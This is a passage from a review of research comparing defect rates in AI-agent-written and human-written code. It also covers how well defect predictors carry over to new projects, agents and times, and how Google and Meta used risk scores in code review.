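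Laboratory studies can give people and models the same task. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 functions that people had written for GitHub projects and had three models each write the same functions from their descriptions. They then used static analysis to check every version.

| Author | Python functions with a warning | Java functions with a warning | Python functions with a security warning | Java functions with a security warning |
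|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 34% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Code from all three models had more security warnings than human code, but the ranking for other warnings depends on the model, the language, and whether warnings are counted per function or per line. Qwen's Java functions had fewer warnings per function than human ones (0.56 versus 0.91), but they were less than half as long, so they had more warnings per line (0.090 versus 0.068).

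Static analysis also doesn't show whether a program works correctly. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) compared solutions to programming problems in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* They found fewer bugs overall in GPT-4o's code than in human code, as measured by the analysis tool SonarQube. Fine-tuning GPT-4o reduced the share of severe problems further, but the fine-tuned model solved only 47% of the tasks on its first attempt, compared with 86% for GPT-4o given sample solutions in its prompt. A team that chose between the two by SonarQube's severity ratings could pick the one that fails more often.

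### Why the results conflict

| Study | AI-written code | Sign of a defect | Compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 merged pull requests | Later bug fix, traced with SZZ | Slightly fewer |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by three agents | Human bug fix in the same file soon after | 0.33 to 0.56 times the expected share |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by three agents | Revert | Fewer for two agents, more for one |
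| Oukay and colleagues | 33,580 pull requests | Reverting commit in the pull request | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits | Static analysis | No comparison |
| CodeRabbit | 320 pull requests | Issue in the company's categories | 1.7 times as many |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | 507,044 functions per model | Static analysis | Depends on model and language |
| Santa Molison and colleagues | Solutions to programming problems | Static analysis | Fewer |

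Code review may explain much of the disagreement. CodeRabbit's figure covers problems that a review would flag, while SZZ finds only bugs that got through review. Review also removes a larger share of agent-authored changes than of human ones. In the full collection that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues drew on, maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and about 85% of human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which 36% of rejected agent-authored pull requests had failed at the task and 15% of merged ones needed human intervention first.

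The following example uses those figures for the agents' changes, and treats every failure or intervention as a defect. The other numbers are invented.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Defective when submitted | 25 | 15 |
| Rejected because of a defect | 8 | 4 |
| Repaired during review | 12 | 4 |
| Changes merged | 77 | 85 |
| Defective after merging | 5 (6.5%) | 7 (8.2%) |

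The agents' changes are 1.7 times as likely as human changes to be defective when submitted, but less likely once merged, so CodeRabbit and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could both be right. A low bug rate after merging also doesn't justify ending review of agents' work, because merging all 100 changes unread would let 25 defects through instead of 5.

Review can't explain every result, because some agents' work may not go through review. Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider often commit code under the developer's supervision without opening a pull request, while most of the pull requests in the collection came from Codex. Studies of commits and studies of pull requests are therefore largely about different agents.

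Commits and pull requests also cover different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus classified the commits and pull requests of Devin, which submits code both ways. Bug fixes made up 46% of its commits but only 27% of its pull requests, while new features made up 21% of its commits and 45% of its pull requests.

Agents' defect rates may look good partly because agents get easier tasks. Documentation, dependency updates and tests were among their most common tasks in the Python pull requests, and a mistake in documentation rarely leads to a bug fix. But 55% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. Kamei and colleagues found that bug fixes were riskier than other changes in open-source projects, so that difference should raise Claude Code's defect rate relative to the human rate. None of the field comparisons adjusts defect rates for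 the type of task.

When AI-written code isn't marked, researchers may count it as human, which makes the two groups' defect rates look closer than they are. If 15% of AI-written changes and 10% of human ones have defects, but 30% of the changes counted as human are really AI-written, the human defect rate will appear to be 11.5%. The ratio between the groups then falls from 1.5 to 1.3. This mislabelling can shrink the difference but can't reverse it, unless the unrecognised AI-written changes are unusually good or bad.

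Several of the studies ended before many bugs could surface. Codex came out in May 2025 and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data on 20 November, so people had about six months to find bugs in its oldest changes and almost no time to find them in its newest. The human changes came from the same periods, so comparing the two groups is still reasonable. But the share of agent-authored changes that introduced a bug fell significantly between the second and third parts of the period. The researchers suggest that developers had learned to use the agents better or that the models had improved. The share could also have fallen because there was less time to find bugs in later changes.

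Finally, the models in these studies are old. The comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from April 2023, and the most recent commits in any of the field studies are from April 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but developers also give them harder tasks, so these figures don't measure the defect rate of current agents.

### Kinds of defect

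Some of the most common problems are easy to find automatically. In the data from Liu and colleagues, 82% of the correctness problems were undefined names. For example, Devin added `cache=cache` to a function call in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, although nothing called `cache` existed there. The program would crash on reaching that line, and a maintainer fixed it after 42 days. A linter, a simple static analysis tool, could have flagged the line before anyone merged it.

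Cotroneo and colleagues found different problems in human and AI-written code. In Java, people tended to write overly complex functions, while AI-written code tended to contain leftover debugging output and unused inputs. In Python, ChatGPT's code had 13,419 warnings about command injection, where an attacker can make a program run their own commands, compared with 2,243 in human code. Human code had far more warnings about missing checks for unusual conditions, with 13,157 compared with 1,539 in ChatGPT's code.

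The test setup explains some of these differences. Almost half of the Python warnings for human code were for using parts of a program that its developers had marked as internal, which people often do on purpose in large projects. The models wrote each function in isolation, so they had fewer chances to do this.

Studies that involve human judgement find more problems with what the code does. Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and sorted the reasons for them:

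| Reason for the revert | Share |
|---|---|
| Unintended side effects or overengineering | 22.3% |
| Incorrect function | 22.1% |
| Poor code quality | 17.7% |
| Problems with dependencies | 12.5% |

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study of 333 bugs in code from older models. The most common kinds were misunderstanding the task and missing unusual cases, which developers in a survey also considered the hardest to find and fix. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional and stability bugs (roughly, wrong results and crashes) were the most frequently reported, though this partly reflects what researchers chose to look for.

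In CodeRabbit's data, readability issues were more than three times as common in AI pull requests as in human ones, and errors in algorithms and business logic were more than twice as common, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. A formatter can fix many of the readability issues automatically, but finding an error in business logic requires knowing what the business wants the code to do.

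### Whether the defects are concentrated

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on where problems occur in AI-written code. All 28,931 correctness problems they found were in 1,650 commits, or 0.5% of the total, an average of 17.5 per affected commit. One missing definition can trigger a warning everywhere the name appears, so there were probably far fewer separate mistakes. The affected commits came from 665 of the 6,299 projects. Some projects may be more prone to these problems, but projects with more AI-written commits also had more chances to have one.

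A predictor can pick out defective commits in advance only if some property, visible when a developer submits the change, is more common in them. The concentration of defects in a small share of commits doesn't show that such a property exists, because any rare problem would affect few commits even if it occurred at random.

Change size is the obvious candidate, but none of these studies reports the defect rate of agent-authored changes by size. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues recorded the size of each change and whether it introduced a bug, but analysed the two separately. They have published their data, so someone could sort the 2,275 agent-authored changes by length and check whether the longest fifth contains more than a fifth of the bug-inducing ones.

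On average, the agents' changes had about as many lines as the human ones, but the size varied by agent. Claude Code and Devin made larger changes than people did in the matched comparisons, while Copilot made smaller ones. A fixed length threshold would therefore flag some agents' changes more often than others'.

There is also little evidence on file types. Liu and colleagues left out tests, documentation and configuration files, so their results can't show whether these are safer than production code. They compare languages only by which warnings are most common in each.

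The only figures available by type of task are merge rates, not defect rates. Maintainers accepted most of the agents' changes to documentation and build settings, but a smaller share of those that implemented functions or connected a program to a language model. A low merge rate is a poor substitute for a defect rate, because most rejected pull requests in the study by Peralta and colleagues had not failed at their task. The lower merge rates may still mean that agents do worse on the harder tasks.

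Knowing which agent wrote the code might help a predictor. In the static analysis by Liu and colleagues, the share of commits that introduced a problem ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. But Copilot had the highest share of pull requests with reverts in the study by Oukay and colleagues, so how risky an agent looks can depend on the measure. Liu and colleagues also caution that the differences they found may come from how people use each tool.

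The type of defect also determines whether a team needs a ranking. A linter can check every change for undefined names in seconds, so reviewers don't need to look for them. Unintended side effects are harder to detect, since the evidence is often in code that the change doesn't touch. A team that wants to predict which agent-authored changes need a human reviewer should run its automatic checks first and label only the defects they miss. Otherwise, the predictor may mostly learn to find changes that the linter would have caught.

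## Whether predictors carry over to new projects, times and authors

A team that has just adopted a coding agent has few labelled changes by that agent, and if the project is also new, it has few labelled changes at all. Until it has more, the team could use a model trained on other projects or on its own developers' past changes. Either model works only if the patterns it learned also hold for the changes it scores.

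### Why borrowed models often fail

Cross-project prediction means scoring code in one project with a model trained on others. Thomas Zimmermann and four colleagues published the best-known test of it, *Cross-project defect prediction*, in 2009. They tried 622 combinations of training and test data, using 28 datasets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Eclipse. They counted a combination as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded.

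Predictors did not always carry over between similar programs. Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers, and a model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. But a model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective parts of Firefox.

The 3.4% success rate makes models borrowed from other projects look worse than they are, because few models reach 0.75 on all three measures even in their own project. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) repeated 24 published methods on 86 program versions. The best model trained and tested within one project met Zimmermann's standard on 11 versions, and the best cross-project methods on four. Calling all the code defective also met it on four, because at least three-quarters of the items in those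 versions were defective. Nine of the ten versions on which any cross-project method succeeded had fewer than 100 items of code, so luck may explain some of the successes.

### Making other projects' data fit

A predictor can fail on a new project because the same number can be normal in one project and unusual in another. Suppose a typical change has 20 lines in the training data and 100 lines in the new project. A model that learned to treat 60 lines as unusually large would flag most of the new project's changes. In 2009, Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed correcting for this by taking the logarithm of each measure and shifting the values until the medians of the two projects matched. In this example, that roughly divides sizes in the new project by five, so a 300-line change counts as a 60-line one.

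Turhan, Menzies and colleagues selected training data instead. For each item of code in the new project, their method finds the ten most similar items in the other projects by comparing the logarithms of measures such as size and complexity. It then trains a model on only these items. For a new project with 500 files, the method would select at most 5,000 training examples. If the project's files are mostly short and simple, the training examples will be too.

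Transfer component analysis (TCA) replaces the original measures with combinations of them. Suppose changes in one project typically have five times as many lines and touch five times as many files as changes in another. Neither measure is comparable across the two projects, but lines per file might be. TCA searches for combinations whose values are distributed similarly in both projects. It is also designed to preserve the differences between items, because a combination that gave every item the same value would match perfectly but be useless. An ordinary model then learns from the new measures. An extension called TCA+ begins by comparing the two datasets and using a set of rules to choose how to scale the original measures.

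The developers of TCA+ reported significantly better predictions in eight open-source projects, according to *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, 2015). But the method becomes very slow with more data because it has to solve equations involving every pair of training items. In *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, Herbold (2018) tried TCA on 17,681 items, which produce a matrix of about 313 million entries, and had no result after 48 hours on a computing cluster.

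The main attraction of these remedies is that they need no labels from the new project. Their main weakness is that they can make the measures look alike across projects but can't detect when a measure relates differently to defects. For example, large changes may be quite safe in the new project if most of them are script-generated files. Only labelled changes from that project would reveal this.

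### Comparisons with simple rules

Herbold tested 26 cross-project methods by the cost of their mistakes, and none beat flagging everything when averaged over three cost measures. One measure assumes that missing a defect costs 15 times as much as checking a clean item, which makes an item worth checking whenever its chance of being defective is above 1 in 16, or about 6%. The defect rates in the two datasets were 34% and 17%, so flagging everything was bound to be hard to beat.

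A team with a fixed review budget can't check everything, so another of the measures, the share of defects found in 20% of the code, is more relevant. Starting with the smallest items found 34% of the defects in one dataset and 32% in the other, and no cross-project method did significantly better. Several did equally well, but mostly because their models gave nearly every item the same label. Herbold broke ties by putting smaller items first, so these methods in effect sorted items by size, smallest first. A method's rank on conventional measures such as AUC was almost unrelated to its rank on costs.

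These tests predicted defects in whole classes of Java code. Kamei and colleagues predicted defects in single changes, and models trained on another project did somewhat better there. They trained a random forest on each of 11 open-source projects and applied it to the other ten, which gave 110 pairs. They left out the six measures of file history and author experience because a new project has no history to calculate them from.

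The average AUC across the 110 project pairs was 0.67, compared with 0.78 when the training and test changes came from the same project. The real difference is probably smaller, because the tests within a project split the changes at random instead of by date. Some pairs did much worse than average. The model trained on Bugzilla had an AUC of 0.38 on Maven, so it usually gave clean changes higher scores than defective ones, while the model trained on Eclipse Platform had an AUC of 0.79 on the same changes. How well a model worked on its own project did not predict how well it worked on others (the correlation was 0.04).

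Combining projects made such failures less likely. When Kamei and colleagues trained one model on all ten other projects, it reached 85% to 96% of the AUC of a model trained on the project itself. Averaging the scores of ten separate models gave 85% to 99%. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because if a project's own model had an AUC of 0.78, random guessing would reach about 64% of it (0.5 ÷ 0.78). The single model's AUC would be 0.66 to 0.75 on that project.

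Using only data from similar projects was not significantly better than using all of it. Kamei and colleagues also tried replacing each measure with its rank among similar projects, on a scale from 1 to 10. This reached only 56% to 84% of the usual AUC, and the lowest result was worse than guessing. They suggest that 11 projects may be too few for this method, which earlier researchers developed on 1,398.

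Even when a model ranks changes about as well in a new project, the share of its warnings that are correct can be very different. The Mozilla model ranked changes about equally well in Mozilla (AUC 0.80) and in Rhino, a JavaScript engine (0.77), but 14% of its warnings were correct in Mozilla and 73% in Rhino. The main reason is that 5% of Mozilla's changes were defect-inducing, compared with 44% of Rhino's. A team that wants to use scores from another project's model as probabilities therefore needs an estimate of its own defect rate.

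A general-purpose language model doesn't need training data from similar projects. In *Project Evolution-aware Prompting of LLMs*, Yeo, Lee and colleagues gave such models a function before and after a change, the pull request's description, and any recent changes to the project's documentation and file structure. Their method's F1 score was on average 19.7% higher than those of the methods they compared it with. But the task was to tell the faulty version of a function from the repaired one, in data with about equal numbers of each. This is easier than finding a few defective changes among many clean ones.

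### How quickly models go out of date

A model's predictions can also get worse over time on the project it was trained on. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied 37,524 changes from Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and OpenStack (a cloud computing platform). One year after training, the models were considerably worse at ranking changes by risk and at estimating the probability that a change would introduce a defect.

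McIntosh and Kamei evaluated the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where lower is better. A predicted risk of 20% scores 0.04 if the change is clean and 0.64 if it is defective. The importance of measures such as size and experience rose and fell from one period to the next, so a model could overestimate or underestimate how much they would matter later.

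McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on data from the last three months. A manager who wants to know which practices lead to defects should use at least six months of data, because the weights from a shorter period may reflect temporary conditions.

Retraining can recover only the performance a model has lost with age. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues described earlier, logistic regression with Kamei's measures lost about 0.05 of its AUC on later changes, so retraining could have recovered roughly that much. The model that used only added lines did better on those changes without retraining, so some teams may gain more from switching to a simpler model than from retraining.

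Late labels make retraining harder. Suppose again that developers find half of the remaining defects every 90 days. They would have found only 28% of the defects in changes merged during the last 90 days, and 64% of those in changes between 90 and 180 days old. The newest changes best represent current work, but most of the defective ones are still labeled "clean". A team can train one model on each age group and compare the two on later changes.

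Upgrading an agent can change its work suddenly, whereas developers' habits usually change gradually. A team that retrains its defect predictor every three months might then use an outdated one for most of a quarter. The team could check for this without labels by comparing the size, spread and risk scores of the agent's changes before and after the upgrade. A large shift suggests that the scores may no longer be reliable, but the new version could make different mistakes even without a shift.

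### From human authors to agents

No published study appears to have trained a defect predictor on human-written changes and then measured how well it finds defects in agent-written ones, so the loss in accuracy from doing this is unknown.

A model trained on human commits may be less accurate on agent commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects, and found that 34% of the agent's commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of the human ones. With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. If agent-written changes are slightly less likely to introduce bugs, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found, the model would also overestimate their risk, though that alone wouldn't affect the ranking. It would be more serious if the model had learned habits of wording that differ between people and agents.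 This is plausible because Nam and colleagues found that code models make little use of what an edit does.

The closest study of agents predicts how much discussion a change will receive. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 33,707 agent-authored pull requests from 2,807 GitHub projects. They labelled the 20% with the most reviews and comments combined as high-effort, then trained a gradient boosting model to identify these from information available at submission, such as the number of lines and files, the file types, the length of the description and whether it included a plan.

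| Test | AUC, full model | AUC, size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Unseen repositories | 0.83 | 0.65 |

On later pull requests, the full model was only slightly better than size alone. In unseen repositories, size was a much weaker guide and the other measures helped more. The size-only model's AUC probably fell because size and discussion were less closely related in the new test data, not because the model failed to learn. A model with size as its only input will normally rank larger changes first whatever data it was trained on.

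High-effort pull requests also seem to have been much more common in the second test set, since the full model's PR-AUC hardly changed (0.88 and 0.87) while its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.83. Comparing the two AUCs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new repository.

Dao and colleagues also trained the model on changes from all but one of the agents and tested it on changes from the remaining one. They report an AUC above 0.95, which is encouraging for a team that switches agents. However, the training data may have included other changes to the same repositories. All the authors were also agents, so the result can't show whether a model trained on people's changes would work.

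Reviews and comments are also a poor substitute for defects. Developers merged 28.3% of the pull requests within about a minute, and almost all of these would count as low-effort even if they contained serious defects that nobody noticed. A harmless change that starts a long argument about naming would count as high-effort. This model could help to estimate review effort, which is the denominator in the formula for the return on review. Using its score as the probability of a defect would prioritize changes that take a lot of effort to review, whether or not they are likely to be wrong.

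The top 20% of the model's ranking contained 69% of the high-effort pull requests. This 20% is a share of pull requests, while the effort-aware metrics described earlier use a share of lines. In the earlier example of ten changes, the two largest are 20% of the changes but contain 70% of the lines. Since Dao's model gives high scores mostly to large changes, a team that started at the top of the ranking and could read only 20% of the lines would review far fewer than 20% of the pull requests.

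### Vulnerability detectors on unfamiliar code

More is known about how unfamiliar code affects models that detect security vulnerabilities. These models assess the code itself rather than the risk of a change, and the evidence comes from security fixes in existing projects. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (October 2026) tested two models on pairs of C and C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version, in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They kept some complete projects, some vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and some kinds of fix out of the training data.

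Overall accuracy was low, at 61% for CodeBERT and 63% for the much larger Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how often CodeBERT classified both functions in a pair correctly.

| Test pairs | Both correct |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 39.5% |
| New kinds of fix | 22.5% |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 | 19.8% |
| New projects | 18.9% |

Guessing separately for each function would get both right 25% of the time. The model's lower figures may arise because it often fails to distinguish the two versions and gives both the same answer. This is a simpler explanation than Ievtushenko and colleagues' conclusion that the model systematically misclassifies the repair. On new projects, the model's accuracy was 51.7% and it got both versions right in 18.9% of pairs, which implies that it gave both the same answer in about 66% of pairs. It flagged about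 54% of the vulnerable functions there and 51% of the repaired ones, so its warnings were nearly useless.

Qwen2.5-Coder's confidence fell much less than its accuracy on functions unlike the training examples. Ievtushenko and colleagues measured how far each function was from the nearest training example, using CodeBERT's numerical representations of code. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68% on the nearest tenth of functions to 54% on the farthest tenth, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 83% to 48% over the same range.

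A team could use a change's distance from the training data to identify where to put less trust in a predictor trained on other code. Distance is only a rough guide, with an AUC of 0.59 for picking out CodeBERT's errors. CodeBERT was also more accurate on the vulnerabilities from 2024 (57%) than on the functions from new projects (52%), even though the vulnerabilities were farther from the training data.

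Better training data may reduce the loss. Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*, cite studies in which detectors lost 40% to 70% of their performance on unseen datasets. One detector's F1 score fell from 85% to 12%. They attribute such losses to duplicated examples, wrong labels and models that can read only short pieces of code, and report that their own model lost just 4% to 6% on the PrimeVul dataset. However, they also list PrimeVul as a source of their training data. Although they removed duplicates, the model may still have trained on code from the same projects, so this result is weaker evidence than a test on projects excluded from training.

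### Testing a borrowed model on past changes

An organisation can test a borrowed model on its own history before using the scores in review. It needs past changes that are old enough to have reliable labels, with a record of when each was merged and which agent version, if any, wrote it. The labels should include defects that reviewers caught before merging. The organisation then scores the changes using only information that existed at submission, and works out which ones the team would have reviewed in the hours it actually has for review each week.

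All the models in the comparison have to score the same changes, or a model can look worse only because its test was harder. The results for human-authored and agent-authored changes should stay separate. The hypothetical results below show the share of defective changes that reviewers would have opened within the budget.

| Ranking | Human-authored changes | Agent-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
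| Borrowed model | 45% | 30% |
| Smallest change first | 35% | 33% |
| Trained on the team's older human-authored changes | 50% | 36% |
| Trained on the team's older agent-authored changes | – | 48% |

The borrowed model could look good on average if most of the test changes are human-authored, but on agent-authored changes it does slightly worse than sorting by size. The last two rows help explain why. Both models come from the same team, so if they learned from equal numbers of changes over the same period, the gap between 36% and 48% is probably due to who wrote the training changes. The 48% also shows that the agent's defects are fairly predictable and that the team would benefit from labeling more of its changes.

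Even if the borrowed model had done well on both groups, the team would still need to check its probabilities. It could count how many of the agent-authored changes with scores near 20% were defective. If only 10% were, and other scores were too high by a similar factor, the team could apply the same correction to all of them. If the scores were too high for one type of task and too low for another, a single correction wouldn't be enough.

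The test also needs enough defects to be informative. A sample of 400 agent-authored changes with a 6% defect rate would contain 24. If the model's ranking covered 12 of them, the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Narrowing that range to between 40% and 60% would take about 100 defects, or nearly 1,700 changes. A busy team may have that many within months, but probably not for every agent version. The team can combine versions for a first estimate, then check whether the newest version's results are clearly different.

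A predictor that does well on past changes is worth a trial on new ones. For the first few months, the team can record the scores without showing them to reviewers, so that the scores don't affect which defects people find. If an upgraded agent arrives during the trial, the team needs to count its changes separately, because the earlier results come from a different author.

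## What happened when companies acted on risk scores

A company can use risk scores to add review to the highest-scoring changes, remove it from the lowest-scoring ones, or do both. If it only adds review, a safe change with a high score wastes some of a reviewer's time, and a defective change with a low score still gets the usual review. If it removes review, a defective change with a low score can be merged without anyone reading it.

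Adding review takes time from reviewers who are already short of it, so a company needs evidence that high-scoring changes are much riskier than others. Removing review frees time, but the company first needs to know how often low-scoring changes cause harm when nobody reads them. This is hard to learn from past changes because somebody usually reviewed them. Google tried to add review, and Meta has both added and removed it.

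### Google's warnings on risky files

By December 2011, Google was warning reviewers about files that had needed many bug fixes. *What's the problem?* (Lewis and Ou, 2011) explains that a program collected every change linked to a bug number and used the bug database to exclude feature requests. It then counted how many of the remaining changes had touched each file. The 10% of files with the highest counts were "hot spots", and reviewers saw a warning when they opened a change to one. Google hoped that they would spend more time on the code or pass it to someone more experienced.

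Development teams that saw an early list complained that it included files they had already fixed. Lewis and Ou therefore gave each fix less weight as it aged, so a file with no recent fixes would drop off the list. They also tried comparing the number of fixes with the number of other changes to the file, because files that change often collect more fixes. The results were unsatisfying because frequent changes are themselves a sign of risk.

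*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) found no detectable change in how developers worked after Google rolled out its warnings. A review by Peters (2013) with the same title lists three things Google's developers had wanted: a message they could act on, an obvious reason for each warning, and a focus on files that were causing problems now. A count of recent fixes provides a clear reason and favours current problems, but it doesn't give a reviewer a specific action to take.

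Google later switched the tool off. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes one of the tool's creators, who explained that the warnings didn't help developers improve the code, whether or not they already knew a file was a hot spot. The creator compared the tool to a compiler that reports that new code is probably buggy without showing where. A warning could also remain after a developer fixed the problem, because the file had recently been buggy. And the warnings risked distracting developers from the messages of Google's existing tools, which found specific bugs.

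The warnings may also have been too common for reviewers to give extra time to each one. If 10% of all files are hot spots, a change that touches five randomly chosen files has a 41% chance of getting at least one warning. The actual rate could have been higher, because hot spots probably change more often than other files.

Warnings may still work in some cases. Lewis and colleagues compared developers' behaviour before and after the tool arrived, which could miss a small effect, and they didn't measure how many bugs developers missed. Some teams found reports on their own files useful for choosing code to restructure. The tool's creator thought automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, were more promising than warnings to people.

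### How Meta scores a change

Meta's Diff Risk Score rates the risk of a single code change instead of a file. It grew out of code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when Meta held back changes because many people were using its services and few engineers were available to fix problems. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts used to list risky parts of the codebase and freeze every change that touched them, even one that only edited a comment. Meta replaced the list with a logistic regression, then compared language models with that regression.

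The best of these models, iDiffLlama, has 13 billion parameters. Meta started with CodeLlama, its public model for code, and trained it further on the company's own code and past changes. Researchers then fine-tuned it on changes labelled 1 if they had caused a serious incident and 0 if they had not. Each training example contains the change's title, the author's test plan, the edited code and a risk-label marker, followed by the label. The model learns to produce the label as its next token.

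Meta computes the risk score for a new change from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "0" and "1". If the model gives "1" a probability of 3% and "0" a probability of 97%, the score is 0.03. Meta can therefore rank thousands of changes that would all get the label 0. Abreu and colleagues decided against asking a model to write out a number because the model might not use the same scale for every change.

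The score is much higher than the real probability of an incident. Only 0.17% of the changes in Meta's test data caused one, but the researchers trained the models on one incident-causing change for every five others. If a score of 50% is accurate for that mixture, the real risk is about 0.8% after the odds correction described earlier. Meta avoids this problem by using percentiles.

The labels are better than most because experts at Meta investigate every serious incident and identify what triggered it. The test used 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, all later than the training data, with 305 incidents. The table shows the share of incidents each model would have caught.

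| Model | Flagging 5% of changes | Flagging 10% | Flagging 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama before fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama, 34 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

iDiffLlama beat a model more than twice its size, probably because it had already learned from past changes as well as ordinary code. It also worked in a second part of the company whose changes were not in its training data. There it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents when flagging 10% of changes, compared with 26.3% for that group's own logistic regression.

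The logistic regression used information about the author, including how many changes they had landed and whether they had created the file. The language model did better with only the title, test plan and code. This is encouraging for agent-authored changes, where measures of experience are unreliable. But the data come from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were common, so they can't show how well the model scores an agent's work.

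### What a low score means

Adams and colleagues give a more favourable example of how the score might perform, in which Meta flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining risk follows from these two numbers:

**relative risk of unflagged changes = (1 − share of incidents caught) ÷ (1 − share of changes flagged)**

Here the risk is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44, times the average. Suppose 100,000 changes cause 170 incidents, the rate in Meta's test data.

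| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents | 102 | 68 | 170 |
| Incident rate | 1.02% | 0.076% | 0.17% |
| Compared with average | 6 times | 0.44 times | 1 |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as risky as an unflagged one, yet about 99% of flagged changes cause no incident. Unflagged changes still cause 40% of incidents because there are so many of them. If flagged changes caused 42.3% of incidents, the share Abreu and colleagues measured, unflagged changes would have 0.64 times the average risk. A stricter cut-off leaves a safer unflagged group. In the same test, the half of changes with the lowest scores had 0.23 times the average risk.

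These rates describe changes that had gone through Meta's normal process, which includes human review. Suppose reviewers had been catching half of the defects that would otherwise have caused incidents. If Meta stopped reviewing the 90,000 unflagged changes, incidents from those changes would double from 68 to 136, and the total would rise from 170 to 238. A change with a low score may therefore be safe only because someone reviewed it.

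Meta first used low scores to relax code freezes, which doesn't require removing review. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta held back only 16% of changes during its winter 2023 freeze. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes landed and there were 52% fewer outages, or 66% fewer outages per landed change. Using the score probably allowed more changes to land. It is less clear that it caused the fall in outages, because tests, products and engineers' work could all have changed between the two winters.

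Meta also reported in August 2025 that more than 10,000 changes had landed "with minimal production impact" during a 2024 partner event that would once have required a code freeze. It did not say how many incidents those changes caused. At the rates measured in 2023, 10,000 average changes would cause about 17 incidents, and 10,000 from the safer half would cause about four. By August 2025, Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing which tests to run. The creator of Google's tool had recommended this kind of automated use.

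### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta has also used high risk scores to add review, and tested the effect in a randomised trial. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in the riskiest 5%. For these, the review tool highlighted risky-looking code and assigned an extra reviewer, chosen for recent work on the same files or with the same author.

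An author who tried to land the change without resolving the risk saw a warning. The author could resolve the risk by getting approval from the extra reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a way to undo the change quickly, such as a switch that turns the new code off. The author could also bypass the warning by giving a short reason, for example that the change was an urgent fix.

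This process avoids two of the problems with Google's warnings. It gives the author something specific to do, and the score applies to the current version of the change, so reworking the code can make the warning go away.

For five weeks, Meta randomly assigned 7,813 risky changes to the new process and 7,981 to the usual one. The table compares the results.

| Measure | Difference with the new process |
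|---|---|
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.09% |
| Versions per change | +4.89% |
| Review comments | +6.18% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to landing | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |

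These increases are relative, so if 40% of risky changes normally ended below the threshold, for example, the new process would raise that to about 44%. The 0.45% increase is in the total time from submission to landing, including time the change spends waiting, though Paraspatki and colleagues call it reviewing time. Active reading time rose by 0.97%.

That is surprisingly little for an extra reviewer. If reviewers normally spent 20 minutes on a risky change, 0.97% would be about 12 seconds. Many of the extra reviewers may have done very little, or replaced someone who would otherwise have read the change. The rise in comments suggests some people looked more carefully, although an average can hide large differences between changes.

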